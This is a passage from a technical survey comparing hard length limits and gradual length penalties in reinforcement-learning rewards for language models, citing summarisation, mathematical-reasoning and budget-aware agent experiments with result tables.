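At the end of the counselling run without penalties, over 90% of replies had at least one of the 20 faults identified during the run with penalties, and the average reply had more than four. Replies from the model trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. The comparison somewhat favours that model, because its training targeted these same faults. Even so, the most common faults never disappeared completely, so imperfect compliance was a problem here too.

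The rules did little to stop faults that none of them described yet. In the run without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew in the same way in the run with penalties, until Baldo and colleagues' system added a rule that explicitly covered this opening.

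## Do hard limits work better than gradual penalties?

In the experiments that test both hard limits and gradual penalties, the size of the penalty for an overlong output has usually mattered more than whether it applies all at once or gradually. Hard limits do worst when few outputs meet them at the start of training. They can match the best gradual penalties when enough outputs pass and the limit is a real requirement.

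### Summaries of a requested length

In *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) trained two models of about 1 billion parameters to summarize news at a requested length. Each prompt asked for exactly, about (within 10%), at most or more than a certain number of words, or for a number between two limits. Japanese prompts gave the length in characters.

The reward depended only on length and took one of four forms:

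- The binary reward is 1 if the summary follows the instruction and 0 otherwise.
- The plateau reward is 0 if the summary follows the instruction. Otherwise it is minus the number of words by which the summary misses.
- The linear proximity reward works like the plateau reward, but a summary that obeys "at most" or "more than" can still lose reward. It loses half a point for every word beyond a 10% margin around the stated number.
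- The exponential proximity reward is exp(0.01 × the linear reward), so a 10-word miss scores 0.90 and a 100-word miss 0.37.

The table shows how often each model followed the instruction on 1,000 test prompts per language.

| Reward | Llama, English | Llama, Japanese | Gemma, English | Gemma, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 28.9% |
| Binary | 49.9% | 28.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
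| Plateau | 70.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 40.1% |
| Linear proximity | 59.6% | 49.0% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| Exponential proximity | 61.2% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 43.4% |

The binary reward came last of the four in every column, even though the table measures exactly what it rewards. In Japanese it brought no improvement.

The results for each instruction suggest why. GRPO compared only four summaries at a time, so a binary reward provided a training signal only when some of the four passed and others failed. The third column below estimates how often this happened for Llama in English at the start of training, using the earlier formula for mixed groups. The formula assumes the same pass rate for every article, so the true shares are probably lower.

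| Instruction | Pass rate before training | Mixed groups of four | After binary reward | After plateau reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.5% | 2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| About | 9.5% | 33% | 23.5% | 77.0% |
| More than | 28.5% | 73% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| Between | 33.0% | 79% | 56.5% | 83.0% |
| At most | 99.0% | 4% | 95.5% | 96.5% |

The binary reward worked best for "more than" and "between", where mixed groups were common from the start. The plateau reward had a much larger advantage for "about", because it can score a summary that misses by 5 words higher than one that misses by 40. Group size probably contributed. At a pass rate of 9.5%, groups of 16 would be mixed about 80% of the time instead of 33%.

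The exponential reward, which rewarded closeness to the limit, lowered Llama's pass rate for "at most" limits from 99.0% to 61.5%. The summaries had moved close to the limit, and those that exceeded it went over by about five words on average.

Fujikoshi and Okadome argue that the plateau reward has the opposite fault, because a model told to write at most 100 words can write 50 without penalty. But their scores imply that training with this reward made these summaries longer. The summaries fell short of the 10% margin by about 33 words on average before training and about 19 afterwards. The starting model already wrote too briefly, and the plateau reward only partly corrected this.

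None of the four rewards checks content. One model trained with the exponential reward summarized an article about a rafting death in 56 words, within its limit of 60. It wrote that the victim's family was appealing against the verdict, but in the article it was the convicted men who could appeal. The study therefore tests length rewards alone, and it is harder for a binary check to work alone than to supplement fluency and coverage scores. Each result also comes from a single training run.

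### Cutting off long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of unnecessary tokens, and the simplest remedy is to cut off long outputs during training. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this amounts to a reward that drops abruptly at the length limit. In the paper's experiments, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −0.5. An answer that reached the limit counted as wrong, so a sound solution that needed one token too many scored 1.5 points lower.

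Their alternative, LASER, keeps the step but makes it smaller. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it is within a target length. Generation can continue to 16,384 tokens, well past the target, so a long correct answer loses only the bonus and still scores far above a wrong one.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both methods and with Arora and Zanette's gradual penalty, described earlier, which compares each correct answer's length with the others' in its group. The first two columns of results are averages over four mathematics tests.

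| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% |
| Cut-off at 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% |
| Cut-off at 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% |
| Gradual penalty, strength 0.2 | 54.7% | 3,085 | 28.1% |
| LASER, target 2,048 tokens | 57.1% | 2,895 | 29.2% |
| LASER, target 8,192 tokens | 60.2% | 4,509 | 31.5% |

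Three of these models ended up using about 3,000 tokens per answer, which makes them easy to compare. LASER's small step did better than both the gradual penalty and the cut-off, so a sudden drop in reward was not the cut-off's main problem. The cut-off did the most harm on AIME, the hardest of the four tests, where over 75% of the starting model's answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with only 15% on the easier MATH test.

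LASER both lets long answers finish and gives them credit when they are correct, so comparing it with the cut-off can't separate the effects of these two changes. How much accuracy the cut-off loses also depends on the rest of the training method. The *DLER* experiments kept a hard cut-off and recovered the lost accuracy by changing the reward normalization and data selection.

A single limit can also be too generous for easy problems and too strict for hard ones. In a version called LASER-D, Liu and colleagues sort problems into three levels of difficulty by how many of the model's answers are correct. About every 20 steps, they set each level's target to the shortest length within which they expect at least one correct answer to fit.

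LASER-D's length targets are based on eight answers per problem, of which six are assumed to be correct for an easy problem, three for a medium one and one for a hard one. If a share P of all answers fits within the target, the expected numbers of correct answers that fit are 6P, 3P and P. To fit one correct answer on average, the target must be long enough for a sixth of the answers to easy problems, a third of those to medium ones and all of those to hard ones. LASER-D is therefore strict only on problems where the model is expected to produce more than one correct answer. With a minimum target of 4,096 tokens, it raised AIME accuracy to 34.2%, compared with 31.0% for a fixed target of 4,096, and used slightly fewer tokens.

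ThinkPrune (Hou et al., 2025) instead tightens the limit over time, training in three stages with cut-offs of 4,096, 3,072 and then 2,048 tokens. This makes it more likely that some answers pass at every stage. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,500. About 27% of answers fit within 4,096 tokens, so 92% of groups of eight contain at least one that fits. If training started at 2,048 tokens, only about 2.5% of answers would fit, and 82% of groups would contain none. The earlier stages should make answers much shorter before the strictest limit applies.

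A gradual penalty still requires choosing a cap. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained partly with a reward for using fewer tokens. The team compared caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The lowest cap substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, while the highest improved it and lengthened responses only moderately. The team went no higher because the token reward depended on the cap, and a higher cap would have made it too weak.

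### A penalty that grows with the score

GR3, the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiplies each answer's score by a factor that falls smoothly with length:

reward = score × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

With α = 0.33, the value the team chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its score, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Because these losses are proportional to the score, extra length takes more points from a good answer than from a bad one. A subtracted penalty takes the same number of points from both, so a policy can make up for bad answers by keeping them short. In the team's tests, subtracted penalties of every strength made answers shrink quickly and lowered task scores.

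The paper also discusses "gates", which are quality conditions that switch on a length penalty and are unrelated to length bands. The condition is usually that the answer is correct, as in the conditional length reward described earlier.

When quality varies by degrees, a gate with a threshold can give a worse answer a higher reward. Suppose the penalty for a long answer is 0.2 and applies only to answers scoring at least 0.5. A long answer that scores 0.51 ends up with 0.31, while one that scores 0.49 keeps the full 0.49. The policy therefore earns more just below the threshold than just above it. GR3 avoids this jump because its deduction rises steadily with the score.

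The team compared GR3 with fixed cut-offs and with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which is gated on correctness:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length term | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Gated penalty, strength 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
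| Gated penalty, strength 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The gated penalty preserved accuracy on AIME but made answers to the easier MATH problems too short. With the weaker penalty, MATH answers were about as long as with the 4,000-token cut-off, but accuracy was 10 percentage points lower. Liu and colleagues similarly found that MATH accuracy fell from 83.9% to between 74% and 78% with this penalty. Early in training, the total reward rose while accuracy fell.

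*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* attributes this to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easy problems. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains much of it. When every answer to an easy problem is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny length penalty into full-sized advantages. The penalty also compares each answer with the group's average, so some answers always count as long, however short they all become. A fixed limit stops favoring shorter answers once every answer fits within it.

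GR3 also uses the group's average, but it discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum score. In addition, α is chosen so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never has a negative advantage. These precautions may matter as much as the multiplication.

On AIME, GR3's advantage over the cut-offs comes partly from its longer answers. On MATH, its answers were shorter than those from the 8,000-token cut-off and more accurate, though only by about one percentage point.

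GR3 also helped with chat, where a reward model scores answers on a continuous scale. On the Arena-Hard test, training an 8-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR3, the score reached 92.8 and the average answer was 1,178 tokens. The chat experiments did not include a hard limit, so they show that a gradual penalty can work but not that it works better than a hard limit.

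### Agents with a fixed budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), at Apple and the University of Oxford, made the broadest comparison. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, they tested ten ways of enforcing a budget in the same training pipeline. They trained agents, which are models that act over several turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next.

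The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, they wrote Python code to carry out a user's requests. Separate training runs limited the number of turns, app calls, or tokens. In BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text, the limit was on turns. Testing both model sizes with each of these four limits made eight experiments.

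The prompt stated the budget, and the agent was told after each turn how much was left. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, before any adjustment for overspending. Lamb and colleagues trained on groups of eight attempts at the same task with the same budget. They subtracted the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

They judged the methods mainly by success within the budget. For each budget, they calculated how many percentage points each method's success rate fell below the highest. The last column below shows each method's average gap, so lower is better. The other columns apply each reward formula to three kinds of attempt.

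| Method | Success at half the budget | Success 20% over budget | Failure 20% over budget | Mean gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus graded penalty | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.6 to −0.1 | 2.92 |
| Zero for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear cost from the first action | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid penalty above the budget | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid penalty throughout | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 4.31 |
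| Exponential decay above the budget | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 4.32 |
| −1 for overspending | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned price alone | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Attempt stopped at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty above the budget | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 14.01 |

The zeroing guardrail, which gives zero for exceeding the budget, came second. Five other methods had gaps within one point of its gap, and differences that small are probably not reliable. Most results come from one training run per method and setting, and when Lamb and colleagues repeated the run with the sigmoid penalty, its results varied by a few points. The experiments therefore support the claim that the guardrail performed about as well as the best gradual penalties, but not that it was better or worse.

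The gradual penalties vary greatly. With the linear penalty above the budget, an agent that completes a task at twice the budget still earns 0.5, and spending more doesn't lower the reward further. The other gradual penalties leave at most 0.24 at twice the budget, and their gaps all lie between 3.75 and 4.32. The linear penalty's weakness, rather than its gradual shape, is the most likely reason for its poor result.

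Lamb and colleagues adapted this linear penalty from *DAPO*, where it starts below the maximum length and reaches full strength at the maximum. In the agent experiments, it starts at the budget and reaches full strength at twice the budget, so the result provides little evidence about *DAPO*'s original version. The exact gap of 14.01 is also uncertain, since three runs with the linear penalty differed by about 10 points at medium budgets. Even so, the sigmoid penalty generally did better than the linear one at tight and medium budgets across the three runs.

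#### Letting an overspending attempt finish

Training code can either stop attempts at the budget limit or let them finish and set the reward to zero for those that went over. Over-budget attempts get no reward either way, but letting them finish reduced the mean gap from 7.56 to 3.33 points.

Stopping an attempt at the limit changes which actions the policy learns from. Suppose the limit is 15 turns, two of eight attempts succeed within it, and the other six would take 25 turns. Successes get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and each long attempt has an advantage of −0.25. If the code lets the long attempts finish, training makes the actions in all 25 turns less likely. If it stops them at the limit, training discourages only the first 15 turns, which may have been sensible, and the policy never learns from the repeated checks or failed repairs that would have followed.

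The training method probably strengthens this effect. It adds up the updates for all tokens without dividing by the length of the attempt, so long attempts also produce larger updates.

Stopping every attempt at the limit also means that the agent never has to finish by itself. Lamb and colleagues point out that staying within the budget during training is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned to stop, since the program forces it to. The advantage is that training is faster, because the computer does not have to generate the extra turns.

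The LASER experiments let long answers both finish and earn credit, so they could not separate the two effects. The agent experiments fill part of this gap, since finishing helped there even without credit.

#### What a reward of −1 does

A reward of −1 makes overspending worse than failing within the budget, and agents trained this way generally stayed within budget most often. But their mean gap in success was 6.00 points, compared with 3.33 for agents trained with a reward of 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the larger penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit.

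A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent is close to its limit. If it continues, it will finish the task within budget with probability q and otherwise overspend. If it stops now, it fails the task but stays within budget. With zero for overspending, continuing earns q on average and stopping earns 0, so even a small chance is worth taking. With −1, continuing earns

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

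which is positive only if q is above 0.5. An agent with a 40% chance of success should give up.

A hard limit in the reward is the right choice if overspending does real damage, such as when every extra call costs money, but not if another program will stop the agent at the limit anyway, because trying to exceed it then adds no expense.

The larger penalty also changes what the policy learns from groups without a success. If exceeding the budget earns a reward of zero, a group in which every attempt fails or exceeds the budget provides no training signal. If it earns −1, attempts that fail within budget get a positive advantage over those that exceed it, so training can make failing within budget more likely.

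#### A learned price for going over budget

The method with the smallest gap subtracts two penalties from the score of any attempt that exceeds its budget. The first is learned during training for each budget, and the second grows with the size of the overrun. Each penalty is at most 0.5, so a successful attempt that exceeds its budget never scores below a failed attempt that stays within budget.

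The penalty weight for exceeding a budget starts at 0 and rises when more than 5% of attempts at that budget exceed it. For the larger model, each update changes the weight by 0.06 times the difference between the observed share of attempts over budget and 5%. If every attempt exceeds the budget, the weight reaches its maximum after nine updates. If 20% do, it takes 56 updates.

Each budget needs its own penalty weight because a single weight would let the policy exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying under generous ones. The average would look acceptable, but a user who asked for a tight budget would rarely get a response that met it.

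A fixed penalty alone has no effect when every attempt in a group exceeds the limit. The graded penalty still differs between an attempt that needed 12 turns and one that needed 19. This probably explains why the gap was 2.92 points with both penalties and 7.46 with the fixed penalty alone.

The argument for penalizing larger overruns more heavily is weaker once some attempts stay within the limit. When agents trained with a reward of 0 or −1 exceeded the limit, they usually did so by comparatively little, even though the size of the overrun didn't affect their reward.

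#### Training on easy and hard budgets together

The choice of budgets may have helped the zeroing guardrail. For each model and resource, Lamb and colleagues set the six AppWorld training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of what an agent trained only for success had used. For the larger model, the turn limits were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

Only about 1% of that earlier agent's attempts would have fitted the tightest budget. At that rate, about 92% of groups of eight would contain no attempt within budget, so a guardrail that zeroes the reward for over-budget attempts would provide almost no training signal. But the same policy also trained on budgets that most attempts could meet, and what it learned there could carry over to the tighter ones. The easy budgets may therefore have served the same purpose as ThinkPrune's early stages.

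One such skill was making several calls to the apps in a single turn. With a budget of 10 turns, agents trained with the zeroing guardrail made about 1.9 calls per turn, and fewer per turn when they had more turns. Agents trained only for success made about one call per turn regardless of the budget.

### What recent production models use

Developers of large models have not settled on one form of penalty. According to Lamb and colleagues, the team behind Kimi K3, a large open model released in 2026, used a reward of −1 for exceeding the budget. The team trained a separate specialist for each level of effort, then trained one model to imitate them all. Lamb and colleagues attribute the linear penalty that starts with the first action to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That penalty's mean gap was only 3.75 points; a different linear penalty came last in the comparison.

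A strict penalty may cause fewer problems in Kimi K3 because each of its separate specialists has to learn only one limit. Lamb and colleagues trained a single agent to adapt to six, so their results for a reward of −1 may not apply directly to Kimi K3.

Smaller systems often combine a correctness condition with a gradual length term. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a search agent that is rewarded for saving budget only when its answer is correct. Part of this reward is the unused share of the budget, so a correct answer that uses 30% of the budget earns 0.7 from that part and a wrong one earns nothing. *ReToolSQL* uses *DAPO*'s gradual penalty with a weight of only 0.1. By its formula, an overlong answer loses at most 0.05 out of a possible 3.8, so the penalty can decide between two otherwise equal answers but will rarely outweigh a correct result.

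### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest failure of a binary reward happened because too few outputs passed at the start of training. In the summary experiments, only 0.5% of summaries met an exact length at first, and the model had no easier version of that instruction to practise on, whereas agents could practise on generous budgets. A developer who wants a hard limit that few outputs meet can loosen it at first, use larger groups of outputs or add a graded penalty for outputs that miss it. Otherwise, a gradual penalty is safer.

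Another difference is whether going over the limit makes an output worthless or only less convenient. Lamb and colleagues counted a success only if it came within budget, which is what the zeroing guardrail rewards, so it is not very surprising that this guardrail did well. In the mathematics experiments, the limit was a proxy for efficiency, and the final test still counted correct answers that were longer than the training limit. A cut-off that treated those answers as wrong trained the model to avoid solutions that the test would have accepted. An advertisement that doesn't fit its space is more like an agent that runs out of budget, so a hard limit suits it better than a gradual penalty.

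The answer also depends on whether the rest of the reward is pass-or-fail or varies by degrees. When it varies by degrees, a gradual length penalty determines how much quality must improve to justify each extra word. Suppose 20 extra words raise a summary's coverage score by 0.1. At 0.004 per word, the penalty is 0.08 and adding the words raises the total reward, but at 0.006 per word it is 0.12 and adding them lowers the reward. A small error in the rate can therefore produce texts that are much too long or too short. A guardrail doesn't require choosing such a rate, but it lets the policy add words without penalty up to the limit.

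There is little direct evidence on which of these problems is worse. *BalCapRL* compared a band with a linear penalty alongside scores that vary by degrees in its image-caption experiments, and the band did better on two of three measures. The agent experiments can't show which is worse for summaries or simplifications, because their budgets set only upper limits. An agent that does too little fails its task and earns at most 0, so it needs no lower limit. A summary that is too short can still score well for fluency and accuracy, so its guardrail needs a lower limit as well.
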